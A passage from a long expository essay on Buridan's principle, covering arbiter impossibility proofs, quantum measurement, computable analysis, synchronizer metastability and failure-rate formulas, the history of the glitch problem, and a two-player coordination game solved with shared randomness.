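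He did not derive this law from quantum mechanics. He believed that discrete quantum values did not provide a way around it, but wrote that he "cannot give any general argument" for this belief and that the Stern–Gerlach case only made it plausible. When he revised the paper in 2012, he added that later work on measurement might make a derivation possible, citing *Operational Quantum Physics* (1995) by Busch, Grabowski and Lahti, whose analysis of the Stern–Gerlach apparatus agrees with his.

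Physicists have since found other proofs that perfect quantum measurements are unattainable. Guryanova, Friis and Huber (2018), in *Ideal Projective Measurements Have Infinite Resource Costs*, show that a measuring device needs infinite resources to become perfectly correlated with the system it measures. *Universal tradeoff relations between resource cost and irreversibility of channels* (2025) proves a related result: a measurement that tells some pairs of quantum states apart with certainty requires infinite athermality, the degree to which a system is out of thermal equilibrium.

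These theorems support Lamport's general outlook but don't prove his law. They limit how accurate a measurement can be, whereas an arbiter in a close case doesn't have to be accurate, only to give one definite answer or the other. A device that was sometimes wrong but always prompt and definite would satisfy both theorems and still violate the law.

A model of the measuring device itself is more relevant. In *Phase Transitions and Quantum Measurements*, Allahverdyan, Balian and Nieuwenhuizen solved the equations for a single spin measured by a small magnet made of N spins. The magnet starts unmagnetised and unstable. The measured spin pushes it towards one of two magnetised states, and the direction of magnetisation is the reading.

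If the push is strong enough, the magnet moves promptly to the correct state. If it is too weak, the possible magnetisations spread out over the whole range between the two final states, and some magnets end up in the wrong one. The paper calls this a "Buridan's ass effect". With no push, the paper's formula gives a settling time of about 3.4 of the magnet's time constants for 1,000 spins and about 23 for 10^20 spins, and the time grows without limit as the magnet gets larger. With a push of fixed strength, the settling time doesn't depend on the magnet's size.

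So even though the measured spin has only two values, somebody has to read it from a larger object, which passes through intermediate states before it gives an answer. This makes Lamport's belief more credible. But the belief is about all possible quantum devices, and the support for it comes from the ones people have analysed. This is the largest gap in the claim that no physical arbiter can be perfect.

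### "Computers are digital"

A computer can compare two stored 64-bit numbers by checking one pair of digits at a time. It always reaches a result within 64 steps, even when the numbers differ by one in the last place. The premise of connected inputs is false here because there are no values between one stored number and the next.

The difficulty returns when the numbers have to be measured. Suppose a digital scale weighs the hay to the nearest gram. Comparing readings of 10,000 and 10,001 grams is easy. But if a bale weighs 10,000.5 grams, the scale has to store one reading or the other, which is a discrete decision about a continuous weight. A scale that reads to the nearest milligram has a thousand times as many of these boundaries. Lamport gives video input as another example, since a camera has to turn continuously varying light into numbers.

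Computable analysis, the study of what programs can calculate about real numbers, has a parallel result. A real number may have infinitely many digits, so a program reads it as a stream of approximations, perhaps one accurate to within a tenth, then one to within a hundredth, and so on. No program can read such a stream and always determine whether the number is negative, zero or positive.

Suppose the number is zero and every approximation is 0. If the program outputs "zero" after reading ten of them, it must also output "zero" for any other number whose first ten approximations could be 0, and some of those numbers are slightly positive. The same problem arises however many approximations it reads, so it can never safely answer. If the number isn't zero, the approximations eventually become accurate enough to show its sign, but the smaller the number, the longer this takes. *Rigorous Function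 Calculi in Ariadne* (2023), a paper about software for calculations with guaranteed error bounds, describes the same situation for comparing two numbers. A program can prove which is larger in finite time if they differ, but it can never prove that they are equal. The paper also states the general theorem behind this, that only continuous operations are computable.

The result depends on how the number reaches the program. *Foundational Analysis Of The Solvability Complexity Index* (2026) points out that finding the sign is trivial in a model of computation that includes exact comparison with zero as a basic step. It also proves that any function becomes computable if its inputs are written in a suitable way. For example, every number could begin with the label "negative", "zero" or "positive". The program would then only have to read the label, but whoever wrote the label, or the scale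 that supplied it, would have to work out the sign first.

Ordinary decimals are a poor alternative to approximations. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) recounts that Turing first defined computable real numbers by their decimal digits, then realised that even multiplication would not be computable. To multiply 0.333… by 3, for example, a program must begin its answer with 0 or 1. As long as it has read only 3s, a later digit could still make the product less than 1 or greater than 1.

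A program can do better if its possible answers are allowed to overlap. Suppose it must describe a number as either "greater than −0.01" or "less than 0.01", so that both answers are true for numbers between −0.01 and 0.01. It can read one approximation accurate to within 0.001, then give the first answer if the approximation is zero or positive and the second if it is negative. This always takes one step. *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces* (2020) describes such tests as computable substitutes for the exact test.

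This arbiter is always prompt and never wrong, but its answer can depend on how the number is represented as well as on the number itself. For 0.0002, both 0.001 and −0.0005 are acceptable approximations, and they produce different answers. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (2023) calls this kind of computation non-extensional.

We could require the answer to depend only on the number, not on how it is represented, as *Decision problems for linear recurrences involving arbitrary real numbers* (2020) does for its algorithms. But then a program that always halts with one of two answers must give the same answer for every real number, because its answer would be a continuous function from the real line, which is connected, to two separate points.

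The overlapping test works because its input is a recorded approximation, and recorded approximations are discrete. An instrument measuring a length of 0.0002 must still record a particular value, such as 0.001 or −0.0005, and as the length varies gradually, the recorded value must jump somewhere.

### "Nature need not be smooth"

Someone might accept all this and still doubt that physical devices have finite gain. The square-root ass, which has infinite gain at the midpoint, is a good test of this doubt. Its equation is:

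dy/dt = sign(y) × √|y|

Here sign(y) is 1 to the right of the midpoint, −1 to the left and 0 at the midpoint. An ass that starts at a positive offset d has an offset of (√d + t/2)² after t seconds, until it reaches the bale. One second after starting extremely close to the midpoint, it is 25 centimetres away from it, on the side where it started. Its position after one second therefore jumps as its starting offset crosses zero.

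In this model the objection succeeds, and an ass placed at random reaches a bale within 1.5 seconds with probability 1. The only exception is an ass placed at exactly zero, whose movements the equation doesn't determine.

But the ass must respond more and more sharply as its offset y from the midpoint shrinks. The gain is 1/(2√y), which is 500 per second at a micrometre from the midpoint, 500,000 per second at a millionth of a micrometre, and grows without limit as y approaches zero. No known amplifier has a gain that rises like this at every scale.

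Suppose instead that the gain cannot exceed 1,000 per second. Within a micrometre of the midpoint, the ass then walks at 1,000 times its offset per second, and further out it follows the square-root rule. It misses a two-second deadline if it starts within about 10^−261 metres of the midpoint. Finite gain therefore restores the failing interval, as the proof requires, but the interval is too narrow to be a practical risk.

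The proof can't settle whether nature contains a device with infinite gain, which is a question for physics. Lamport relied on physicists having generally required that a meaningful theory make a system's behaviour depend continuously on its initial conditions. That is a good reason to expect continuity, but a weaker one than a derivation from known laws.

However, giving up continuity may not be enough to escape the conclusion. In *A new explanation of the glitch phenomenon*, Anderson and Gouda (1991) studied a discrete model of circuits that run without a shared clock. They showed that even in this model, under what they call "very mild restrictions", no arbiter is free of glitches. They presented this as evidence against a long-standing conjecture that glitch-free arbiters are impossible because of continuity.

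Their result shows that a circuit model can rule out perfect arbiters without containing any continuous quantity, but not that every discrete model does so. *Unfaithful Glitch Propagation in Existing Binary Circuit Models* criticised other models with only two signal values for making short pulses too easy to filter out, and filtering short pulses is closely related to arbitration. Continuity is therefore sufficient for the problem but not necessary, and whether a discrete model rules out perfect arbiters depends on its details.

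### "It is too rare to matter"

The last objection concerns how often failures occur, not whether the premises are true. The proof shows only that failures exist, and how often a particular device fails is an empirical question. The square-root ass with limited gain is a case where failures exist but are negligible. But a failure rate that is tiny for one decision can be serious for a machine that makes millions. An arbiter that fails once in a billion decisions and makes a million decisions a second will fail about every 17 minutes.

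Experts have also misjudged how common the failures are. Lamport repeats a story from Charles Molnar, a pioneer of the subject, about a reviewer who rejected an early paper on the problem. The reviewer reasoned that if the problem existed, every expert would know about it, and since he was an expert and didn't, it must not exist. Lamport had similar trouble with his own paper, which one reviewer for *Science* suspected was "an elaborate joke", though another thought it was of major philosophical importance.

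As in his comparison with Kepler's law, Lamport treats the principle as a practical warning of occasional long delays, not of infinite ones, which people can't observe. According to Lamport, a test circuit that searches for the hard inputs can make an arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds. He also thinks some computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason before their designers knew about the problem.

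Lamport and Palais limit the proof's conclusion in a similar way. If a theory closely approximates a device, its proof justifies concluding that the device will sometimes take very much longer than usual, but no approximate theory can establish whether the time is "really" unbounded.

In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport suggests that the principle may be a fundamental law of nature that can't be derived from others, and compares it in this respect with the second law of thermodynamics. This goes well beyond the proof, which derives the principle from continuity. The principle could be fundamental only if it also held where nobody can establish continuity, as in quantum measurement. The evidence that it does is that particular attempts to get around it have failed. This makes the suggestion reasonable, but a single working counterexample would refute it.

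### Can people be sure of deciding in time?

One philosophical argument applies the proof to people and concludes that no one is guaranteed to be decisive. A driver, a hungry person choosing which of two dates to eat, and a job candidate choosing between two answers before the next question all have to make a discrete decision in limited time. Because their circumstances can vary continuously, none of them is guaranteed to decide in time, however rational they are.

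The next step in the argument is to infer that responsibility for omissions differs from responsibility for actions. A bystander, for example, sees a swimmer in trouble and is torn between jumping in and throwing a rope. Either would have worked, but the swimmer drowns while the bystander is still deciding. If her hesitation was the kind that Buridan's principle makes unavoidable, she may not be to blame for failing to act. Somebody who deliberately does something harmful can't offer this excuse, because they did manage to decide.

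A critic could say that the bystander acted wrongly, even if nobody should blame her. The argument's reply is that this distinction is possible, but that it is odd to call behaviour wrong when it is consistent with Buridan's principle. That reply is weak, since every wrong act is consistent with the laws of nature.

The argument requires both that circumstances vary continuously and that the person's state depends continuously on them. It largely assumes the second condition by treating the differences between people and circuits as irrelevant. Branicky criticised the same gap in other writers' proofs about arbiters. The assumption is plausible for a brain made of ordinary matter, but nobody has derived it from a detailed model of how people decide.

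The proof shows that for any deadline, some possible situations will leave a person undecided, but it doesn't show that her actual situation could have been one of them. For example, a driver who reaches a railway crossing an hour before the train is far from the boundary between crossing and waiting, so the principle doesn't excuse him if he hesitates on the track.

To excuse an omission, we would need evidence that the person was close to a boundary and hesitated for this reason, not out of fear or inattention. The principle can't supply that evidence, because it is compatible with such hesitation happening once in a thousand decisions or once in a trillion. It may also excuse less than it seems to. A driver who hits a tree because he couldn't choose a side in time may not be to blame for the hesitation, but he could have braked when he first saw the tree.

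## Metastability in arbiter and synchronizer circuits

Computer circuits are the best place to check Buridan's principle quantitatively, because engineers can calculate how often a circuit will fail to decide in time from its estimated time constant and the time available.

Most computers run on a clock, a signal that ticks at a steady rate. Stored bits change just after a tick, and designers make sure they settle before the next one, so no circuit within the system has to read a bit while it is changing. Branicky notes that the arbiter problem doesn't arise in such a system because the possible inputs have gaps between them.

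A signal from outside, such as a keystroke or data from a chip with its own clock, can change at any moment, including the moment of a tick. The computer then has to decide whether the signal arrived before or after that tick. The arrival time varies continuously, but the answer must be one or the other.

In his 1992 talk *Metastability Lecture*, Molnar described running into this problem in 1963 while designing the LINC, a computer for biology laboratories. One of its instructions made the program skip a step or not, depending on a signal from an experiment. To skip, the computer added an extra 1 to its program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. In the first design, the signal went straight to all the flip-flops in the counter. Counting from 15 to 16 changes five binary digits, from 01111 to 10000. If the signal changed just as the clock ticked, some flip-flops responded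 and others didn't, and the computer went to an unintended address.

The textbook solution was a synchronizer, an extra flip-flop that would read the signal at one tick and give the whole counter a definite 0 or 1 by the next. Molnar's team added one, but the LINC still occasionally lost control because the extra flip-flop sometimes hadn't settled on 0 or 1 by the next tick.

### A latch between 0 and 1

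Ginosar's *Metastability and Synchronizers* (2011) explains this failure using a latch, the part of a flip-flop that holds the bit. A latch contains two inverters in a loop. An inverter turns a high voltage into a low one and vice versa, so the loop has two stable states, each with one side high and the other low. The input sets the voltages on both sides until the tick, when the latch disconnects the input and closes the loop. If the input was changing at that moment, both voltages may be about halfway between high and low.

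Let v₁ and v₂ be the voltages on the two sides, measured from the balance point. Near that point each inverter acts as an amplifier that multiplies its input by −G, and it has to charge a capacitance C through a resistance R. This gives two equations:

RC × dv₁/dt = −G × v₂ − v₁

RC × dv₂/dt = −G × v₁ − v₂

Subtracting the second from the first gives an equation for the difference V = v₁ − v₂:

RC × dV/dt = (G − 1) × V

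A starting voltage difference V₀ grows to V₀ × e^(t/τ) after t seconds, where τ = RC/(G − 1). The same equation describes the ass that walks faster the further it is from the midpoint, with distance in place of voltage. A larger capacitance or a lower amplifier gain makes τ longer.

In one of Ginosar's simulations, the voltage difference starts at a microvolt and takes 11.5 time constants to reach the roughly 0.1 volts needed for the transistors to switch fully. After seven time constants it is still only about a millivolt, so on an ordinary voltage graph the latch seems to do nothing for most of the time and then suddenly switch.

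The latch is still undecided after t seconds only if V₀ was within 0.1 × e^(−t/τ) volts of zero. If V₀ is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 volts, the probability of this is e^(−t/τ).

Engineers sometimes say that a metastable latch stays in the middle until some random process knocks it out. Ginosar thinks people shouldn't take this explanation too seriously. Thermal noise of a microvolt to a millivolt only shifts the latch's starting point, just as random jolts only shifted the starting point of Buridan's ass.

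### How often a synchronizer fails

The failure rate of a synchronizer depends on five quantities:

- F_C is the clock frequency, in ticks per second.
- F_D is the number of times per second that the input changes.
- T_W is the length of the window around each tick in which a change of input can make the latch metastable.
- S is the time the latch has to settle before another circuit reads it.
- τ is the time constant of the latch.

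The time between ticks is 1/F_C. If a change is equally likely to come at any point in that time, it falls in the window with probability T_W × F_C. With F_D changes per second, the latch becomes metastable T_W × F_C × F_D times per second. Each time, it is still undecided after S seconds with probability e^(−S/τ). Multiplying these gives the number of failures per second, and the mean time between failures (MTBF) is one divided by that:

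MTBF = e^(S/τ) / (T_W × F_C × F_D)

Ginosar's first example is a then-modern chip with a 1 GHz clock, an input that changes 100 million times a second, and a window of 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The latch becomes metastable 2 million times a second, or once every 500 clock cycles. But it has a full cycle of 1,000 picoseconds to settle, and τ is 10 picoseconds, so S/τ is 100. Since e^100 is about 2.7 × 10^43, the formula gives 4.3 × 10^29 years between failures, which Ginosar rounds to 4 × 10^29.

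His other example is a chip running hot on a low supply voltage, which raises τ to 100 picoseconds and T_W to 200. The clock stays at 1 GHz, and the input now changes only 1,000 times a second, so the latch becomes metastable just 200 times a second. But with one clock period to settle, e^100 has become e^10, which is about 22,000. Adding flip-flops in a row gives the signal more time:

| Flip-flops | Time to settle | MTBF from the formula | Published figure |
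|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 nanosecond | 110 seconds | about one minute |
| 3 | 2 nanoseconds | 28 days | about one month |
| 4 | 3 nanoseconds | 1,693 years | 1,000 years |

The published figures are rough, particularly the first and last. But for the four-flip-flop circuit, a 2% error in τ would change the result more than the rounding does, and few designers know τ that precisely. Each extra flip-flop multiplies the MTBF by about 22,000 and delays the signal by one more clock period.

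### What the second flip-flop does

The simplest circuit of this kind is the two-flip-flop synchronizer. Both flip-flops read their inputs at every clock tick. The first reads the outside signal and may become metastable. The second reads the first's output a full clock period later, when that output has almost certainly settled.

Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 1 just as the clock ticks. If the first flip-flop settles to 1, the second passes on a 1 at the next tick. If the first settles to 0, it reads the signal again at the next tick, when the signal is steady at 1, and the second passes on a 1 at the tick after that. Either way, the rest of the computer receives a clean change from 0 to 1, and only its timing is uncertain, by one clock cycle.

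The synchronizer turns an in-between voltage into a choice between two clock ticks, each with probability near one half when the timing is close. This helps because either tick is acceptable. The synchronizer fails only if the first flip-flop takes almost exactly one clock period to settle, so that its output changes just as the second flip-flop samples it.

For this to work, the signal has to stay at 1 long enough for the first flip-flop to read it twice. The sender has no information about the receiver's clock speed, so the receiver sends back an acknowledgement, which has to pass through a synchronizer on the sender's side. By Ginosar's count, the round trip can take six clock cycles, plus another six if both signals must return to 0 before the next message. The time a signal spends travelling along the wire between the two flip-flops is subtracted from S, and Ginosar says many synchronizers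 have failed because designers placed the flip-flops too far apart.

### When two circuits read the same signal

A random choice between two clock ticks is harmless only if the computer makes it once. If two synchronizers read the same signal, one may settle to 1 and the other to 0, and for one clock cycle different parts of the machine act on different values.

Ginosar describes an interplanetary spacecraft, which he calls J, that had run for a year of full tests without a fault when its power supply burned out in the laboratory. An expert eventually traced the failure to two synchronizers that read the same signal in parallel and produced different outputs. The mismatch put the control logic into an inconsistent state in which it turned on too many units at once and overloaded the power supply. Ginosar doesn't identify the spacecraft, so the story is hard to check, but the mechanism is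 the same as in the LINC's first program counter.

A single synchronizer can cause the same trouble if its output is still undecided when several flip-flops read it. Beer, Cox and colleagues point out in *Variability of Multistage Synchronizers* that some flip-flops may then register a high voltage and others a low one. Each flip-flop holds a valid bit, but the designer may not have allowed for the combination.

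For this reason, designers avoid passing an ordinary binary number between two clocks by synchronizing each bit separately. When the number changes from 01111 to 10000, some bits might arrive a cycle before the others, and the receiver would read a number that the sender never sent. One solution is for the sender to hold the number steady and synchronize a single "ready" signal. Another is to use a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. If the receiver reads a count while it is changing, only one bit is in doubt, so the receiver gets either the old count or the new one. Buffers that carry data between two clocks commonly use Gray codes to track how full they are.

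### Arbiters that wait until they have decided

A synchronizer has to pass on its output at the next clock tick, whether or not it has decided. Some circuits have no clock and can wait for a decision. *Architectural Design of a RAM Arbiter* (2014) compares the arbiter in such a system to a traffic officer at a junction. If one request arrives, the arbiter grants it and holds back any other until the first action has finished. If two arrive together, it must decide which goes first, with no time limit.

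The usual design combines a latch with a filter. The requests push the latch one way or the other, and the filter withholds both grants until the two sides of the latch are clearly different. While the latch is metastable, the rest of the system receives no grant, so it cannot act on an undecided result. In *Fourth Class Handout*, Sutherland (2010) used such a circuit, called a mutual exclusion element, to stop a flow of data in a clockless system without producing invalid pulses that would damage the data.

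Kinniment's lecture slides (2009) describe mutual exclusion elements as fast, though not reliably fast on every decision, and synchronizers as unreliable. With the time constant of 100 picoseconds from Ginosar's hot chip, a two-flip-flop synchronizer delays every signal by about a nanosecond and still fails every 110 seconds. A waiting arbiter with the same latch would take an average of 100 picoseconds to settle when it became metastable. It would need more than a nanosecond in about one in 22,000 of these cases, and its answer would then be late but still correct. Waiting is usually better if whatever depends on the answer can wait too.

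Removing the deadline still doesn't make a perfect arbiter possible. Mendler and Stroup proved this from five requirements:

1. Requests can arrive at any time, with no fixed relation between them.
2. If requests last long enough, the arbiter eventually grants one of them.
3. The arbiter doesn't withdraw a grant while the request lasts.
4. When a request ends, the arbiter withdraws its grant.
5. The arbiter never grants both requests at once.

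Each of the five requirements is reasonable, and they don't contradict one another, since Mendler and Stroup describe a machine with discrete steps and discrete signals that meets them all. Dropping one can make the task trivial. Without the last requirement, two plain wires connecting each request to its own grant would be enough, and without the second, so would an arbiter that never grants anything.

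If an arbiter is continuous and always grants a request, it must sometimes grant both requests, as the earlier argument about the coloured square showed. Mendler and Stroup also show that the timings for which this happens fill a region with nonzero area, so if the two request times are random, the arbiter has some chance of granting both.

An arbiter that sometimes hangs forever can do much better, since the set of timings that make it hang may have zero area. Mendler and Stroup thought this was plausible for a widely copied arbiter from Mead and Conway's textbook on chip design, though they knew of no proof. A designer does better to let the arbiter wait, because forcing a decision in every case can only replace endless waiting with double grants. Mendler and Stroup suspected that some arbiters sold as free of metastability had this kind of fault, in forms that laboratories had not yet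 detected.

They accepted that commercial arbiters can be "hugely reliable" and that engineers can push failure rates below any limit above zero. They were more worried about software that checks chip designs by mathematical proof. If the software's library describes an arbiter as both perfect and continuous, its assumptions contradict each other, and a proof that relies on them is worthless.

Branicky doubted that results about unlimited time have much practical importance, because real devices always contain a little noise. His doubt is reasonable for arbiters that wait, since noise makes the probability of waiting forever zero and leaves only the ordinary problem of an occasional long delay. But noise doesn't help an arbiter that always forces a decision. The timings that produce a double grant fill a region, which noise can shift but can't remove, because the proof applies separately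 to each history of noise.

### How engineers discovered the problem

Engineers found this problem more than once. According to Ginosar, the ENIAC computer already used synchronizers in the 1940s, and Lubkin published the first mathematical analysis of them in 1952. According to Lamport's account of his paper with Palais, designers forgot what they had learned in the 1950s and rediscovered it in the early 1970s. Lamport and Palais took up the question after a colleague noticed that one of Lamport's algorithms, which let one process read a register while another wrote to it, implicitly required a working arbiter.

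A few people had kept working on it in between. In 1966 Ivor Catt published a short paper, and Littlefield and Chaney wrote an internal memo at Washington University called "The glitch phenomenon". In April 1972 the university held a workshop on synchronizer failures, where participants learned that computers from several manufacturers were failing at significant rates for this reason.

*Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits* (Chaney and Molnar, 1973) then presented oscilloscope photographs of flip-flops failing to decide. In one fast type of circuit, the output hovered between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time. In another, both outputs swung up and down together several times before settling. A widely used commercial flip-flop switched cleanly but late at two input timings and produced pulses of varying width at a third. Chaney and Molnar knew of no commercial flip-flop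 whose specification let a designer predict how often it would fail as a synchronizer.

Many engineers didn't accept this. Molnar recalled that journals rejected his group's early papers. Circuit designers replied "Of course. So what," while system designers said it couldn't be true, because flip-flops deal only with zeros and ones. The journal that had rejected Lamport and Palais's paper published a less general result six years later, with a proof that Lamport considered more complicated.

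Others accepted the problem but thought they had solved it. Chaney built and tested circuits that another author had proposed as a cure, and reported in *Comments on "A Note on Synchronizer or Interlock Maloperation"* (1979) that they didn't work. In 1981 Leonard Marino proved that no digital circuit can reliably avoid, resolve or detect metastability. Thirty years later, the magazine editors who introduced *Metastability and Synchronizers* still thought the topic "inadequately understood".

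### Failure rates in current chips

Engineers still use the same formula. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) gives it in the form above and adds that newer models estimate a range for the MTBF, because τ and T_W vary with temperature, voltage and small manufacturing differences.

A synchronizer fails far less often when its signal has more time to settle. Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)* (2026) gives an example with a 2 GHz clock, an input that changes 400 million times a second, a window of 20 picoseconds and a τ of 35 picoseconds. If the signal has about one clock cycle to settle, the synchronizer fails every 42 milliseconds. With two cycles it fails every 8 hours, and with three it fails about every 620 years. Even that may not be enough, because a chip with 600 synchronizers that each fail once in 600 years will fail about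 once a year.

For decades, designers expected τ to shrink along with transistors, as the delay of an ordinary logic gate did. In 2010, Beer, Ginosar and colleagues reported in *The Devolution of Synchronizers* that τ had stopped shrinking. They measured a τ of about 100 picoseconds on a 65-nanometre chip, where designers would have expected less than 30. Across three generations of a programmable chip, τ fell from 57 to 51 picoseconds and then rose to 73. If a synchronizer has a nanosecond to settle, a τ of 100 picoseconds instead of 30 makes failures about ten billion times more frequent.

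Kinniment's slides explain why a latch can slow down while other gates speed up. A normal gate's input voltage is high or low, which turns one of its transistors fully on. A metastable gate's input voltage is in the middle, which may not be enough to turn on either transistor properly when the supply voltage is low. The amplifier is then weak, and τ is long.

The trend depends on the circuit as well as the size of its transistors. Kumari (2017), in *Impact of process variations and technology scaling on synchronizer performance*, simulated three types of flip-flop in technologies from 180 nanometres down to 7. One type had the lowest τ, which fell as the technology shrank, but it was much slower than the others in normal operation. So designers can still get a short τ if they accept a slower flip-flop. Meanwhile, they need a short τ in more places. *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition*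 (2026) lists four trends that make failures more frequent: faster clocks, more clocks per chip, lower voltages and smaller transistors.

A few extra transistors can greatly reduce a synchronizer's MTBF. In *Eleven Ways to Boost Your Synchronizer*, Beer and Ginosar describe flip-flops with transistors added for factory testing, which raise the τ of one of the two latches by about 24%. They say this reduces the MTBF in their example from almost 130 years to one month, but that drop would require τ to rise by 24% for the whole flip-flop. In their simulations, the overall τ rises by only about 10% because the other latch is unaffected, and the formula then gives an MTBF of roughly five years.

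The formula can be inaccurate if the two clocks come from the same source, because it assumes that the input is equally likely to change at any point in the clock cycle. Beer and Ginosar show that with clocks of 125 and 150 MHz made from one reference, changes cluster around only five points in the cycle. If the dangerous window lies between those points, the synchronizer will almost never fail, but if it lies on one of them, failures may be far more common than the formula predicts. The first case is similar to having gaps in the input range, except that small variations in the clocks blur the points.

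Designers cannot observe an MTBF of 10^29 years, so they extrapolate from measurements at shorter delays. In their 65-nanometre tests, Beer, Ginosar and colleagues counted how often a flip-flop was still undecided after different short delays, in runs lasting two minutes to six hours, and calculated τ from how quickly the count fell as the delay grew. In the study of multistage synchronizers, Beer and colleagues say that physical measurements usually cover only the first stage, because measuring later ones would take an unbounded time. The exponential law is well supported at delays short enough to test, but the very long times rest on calculation and simulation.

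Some circuits must respond too quickly to wait for a synchronizer. When a processor's workload suddenly increases, its supply voltage can drop within a few clock cycles, and the chip has to slow its clock before the drop causes logic errors. To detect the drop, a circuit must decide whether a continuously varying voltage is too low, and an ordinary synchronizer would take several of those cycles to produce a reliable result.

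*Latch Based Design for Fast Voltage Droop Response* (2025) proposes latches whose outputs stay at a fixed value until their internal voltages have settled, like the filter in a waiting arbiter. An undecided latch can make a clock tick late, but it can't send out an in-between voltage. The rest of the circuit uses the latches' outputs immediately instead of waiting for the signal to pass through a chain of flip-flops. In simulation, the extra circuitry raised τ only from 106 to 108 picoseconds.

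Srinivas, Jones and colleagues built this design on a test chip (*Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits*, 2026). The clock slowed when it should, without glitches. They also fed the circuit voltages between logic 0 and logic 1 to try to provoke metastability, but they couldn't confirm that it had occurred. They couldn't see the voltages inside the latches, and their tester assembled each picture from many runs, so only behaviour that repeated every time showed up clearly.

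## Two agents that must make the same choice

In the spacecraft whose power supply burned out, two synchronizers read the same signal and settled on different bits. Jessica Taylor's blog post *Buridan's ass in coordination games* (2018) analyses a game in which two players can fail in the same way.

Two players with the same goal each choose X or Y. If both choose X, each gets 1. If both choose Y, each gets u, a number between 0 and 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing. They can agree on a strategy before they learn anything about u, but they can't communicate afterwards.

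If both players knew u exactly, they could choose Y whenever u is at least 1 and X otherwise. They would always match and get the larger of 1 and u. In Taylor's version, each player sees u with a small error, and the two observations are drawn independently and uniformly between u − ε and u + ε. If they still use the same rule when u is exactly 1, each player is as likely to see a number below 1 as above it, so they mismatch half the time and get 0.5 on average.

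Taylor proved that no other strategy avoids a loss of this size. If the players choose independently, given what they observe, then for some u their expected payoff is at least 0.5 below the best possible.

### Why independent choices must sometimes clash

Let p(u) be the probability that player 1 chooses Y when the true value is u. It is the average of player 1's strategy over observations from u − ε to u + ε.

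This average is continuous in u, even if the strategy itself jumps. When u rises by a small amount h, the range of possible observations slides up by h. The old and new ranges overlap except for a fraction h/(2ε) of their length, so p changes by at most h/(2ε). If ε is 0.0001, for example, raising u by 0.00001 changes p by at most 0.05.

There are then three cases:

1. Player 1 chooses Y at least half the time when u = 0. Matching on Y pays nothing there, so the pair scores only when both choose X. They get at most 0.5 on average when they could have had 1.
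2. Player 1 chooses Y at most half the time when u = 2. Even if player 2 somehow always matched, the pair would get 2 at most half the time and 1 otherwise. That averages at most 1.5, when they could have had 2.
3. Neither of these is true, so p is below one half at u = 0 and above one half at u = 2. By continuity, p is exactly one half at some u in between. Player 2 chooses independently, so she has a one-half chance of matching whatever she does. The pair gets at most half of the best payoff, and since the best payoff is at least 1, they lose at least 0.5.

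The third case uses the same argument as the case of the ass, with a probability in place of a position. More accurate observations narrow the range of u in which the players choose differently, but the loss at the worst u is still at least 0.5. The simple rule "choose Y if you see at least 1" comes very close to this limit. Always choosing X prevents every mismatch, but the pair then loses 1 when u = 2.

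Unlike Lamport, Taylor didn't have to assume that the decision maker is continuous. Even if each of her players had a perfect arbiter, which compared the observation with 1 instantly and without fail, the pair would still clash, because the errors in the observations make p continuous. Her result therefore doesn't depend on whether nature contains devices with infinite gain. She also points out that the proof uses the errors only to make p continuous, so players who see u exactly have the same problem if their probabilities of choosing Y vary continuously with u.

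Both players, unlike the ass, take a definite action on time, but they are indecisive in that each chooses between X and Y with probability near one half. This would be harmless for a player on her own, since X and Y are worth almost the same when u is near 1. It is harmful here because the two players randomize independently, so they may choose differently.

### A threshold that both players draw at random

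Taylor also shows that the players can avoid almost all of this loss if they both see the same random number R, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a slight variant of her rule, each player chooses Y if their observation is at least 1 + dR, where d is a small width they agree on beforehand. Both players therefore use the same threshold, which lies between 1 and 1 + d.

Suppose ε is 0.0001 and d is 0.02. The players mismatch only if the threshold falls between their two observations. The observations are at most 0.0002 apart and the threshold is spread over a range of 0.02, so this happens at most 1% of the time. The loss from a mismatch is at most about 1.02, so mismatches add at most about 0.01 to the expected loss. The players can also lose by matching on X when u is a little above 1, but never by more than about 0.02, because both choose Y once u exceeds 1.0201. The expected loss is therefore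 at most about 0.03 for every u. This bound is loose, and a closer calculation gives a worst expected loss of about 0.008.

A wider range for the threshold makes mismatches rarer, but the players then match on the worse option more often. Taylor sets d to 2√ε, which is 0.02 here, and centres the range on 1. With this choice the possible loss shrinks as the observations improve: errors a hundred times smaller make the limit ten times smaller. Without R, it would stay at 0.5. (One step of her proof assumes that any match pays at least 1, which isn't true if the players match on Y when u is slightly below 1. Her limit holds anyway, because such a match costs very little.)

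Each player's probability of choosing Y still rises continuously with u and passes through one half, at about u = 1.01 in the example. The players are still indecisive near that point, but this is harmless because they both use the same random number to choose.

The method extends to any number of players and actions, as long as the players share a goal. They list every joint plan and agree on a number c, and each player gives a plan with payoff v a weight proportional to e^(cv). Each player divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments in proportion to the weights, and plays their part in the plan whose segment contains R. The players' estimates of the payoffs differ slightly, so their segments end at slightly different points, but R rarely falls between those points. A larger c favours the best plans more strongly but makes the segments more sensitive to errors in the estimates. With a suitable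 c, the expected loss goes to zero as the errors do.

Taylor wanted to know whether players who each improve their own choices will end up with a good joint decision, including players who predict each other with reflective oracles. A good joint decision is harder to reach when players choose independently. Suppose u is 1.5 and both players always choose X, which pays 1. Both choosing Y would pay 1.5, but if each independently chooses Y with a slowly rising probability, their average payoff first falls, to 0.6 when the probability is 0.4. If one shared coin instead picks Y for both with the same rising probability, their average payoff rises steadily from 1 to 1.5.

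### Does the pair need randomness at all?

Several commenters on the post doubted that randomness helped. One asked why the players couldn't agree on R = 0.5 in advance. Taylor replied that, by her first result, they would then fail for some u. The commenter answered that this is true of every value of R, so drawing R at random couldn't help.

The commenter is right about average payoffs if the players are Bayesians, who assign probabilities to the possible values of u before they start. The expected payoff from a random R is then an average of the payoffs from fixed values of R, so some fixed value must do at least as well. Taylor had said in the post that such players need no randomness, shared or separate.

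In the running example, if u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the pair loses only about 0.00003 on average with a fixed threshold of 1, because u is rarely close enough to 1 for the players to choose differently. With the random threshold, they lose about twice as much. Even if the players expect u to be very close to 1, they can agree on a fixed threshold of 1.01.

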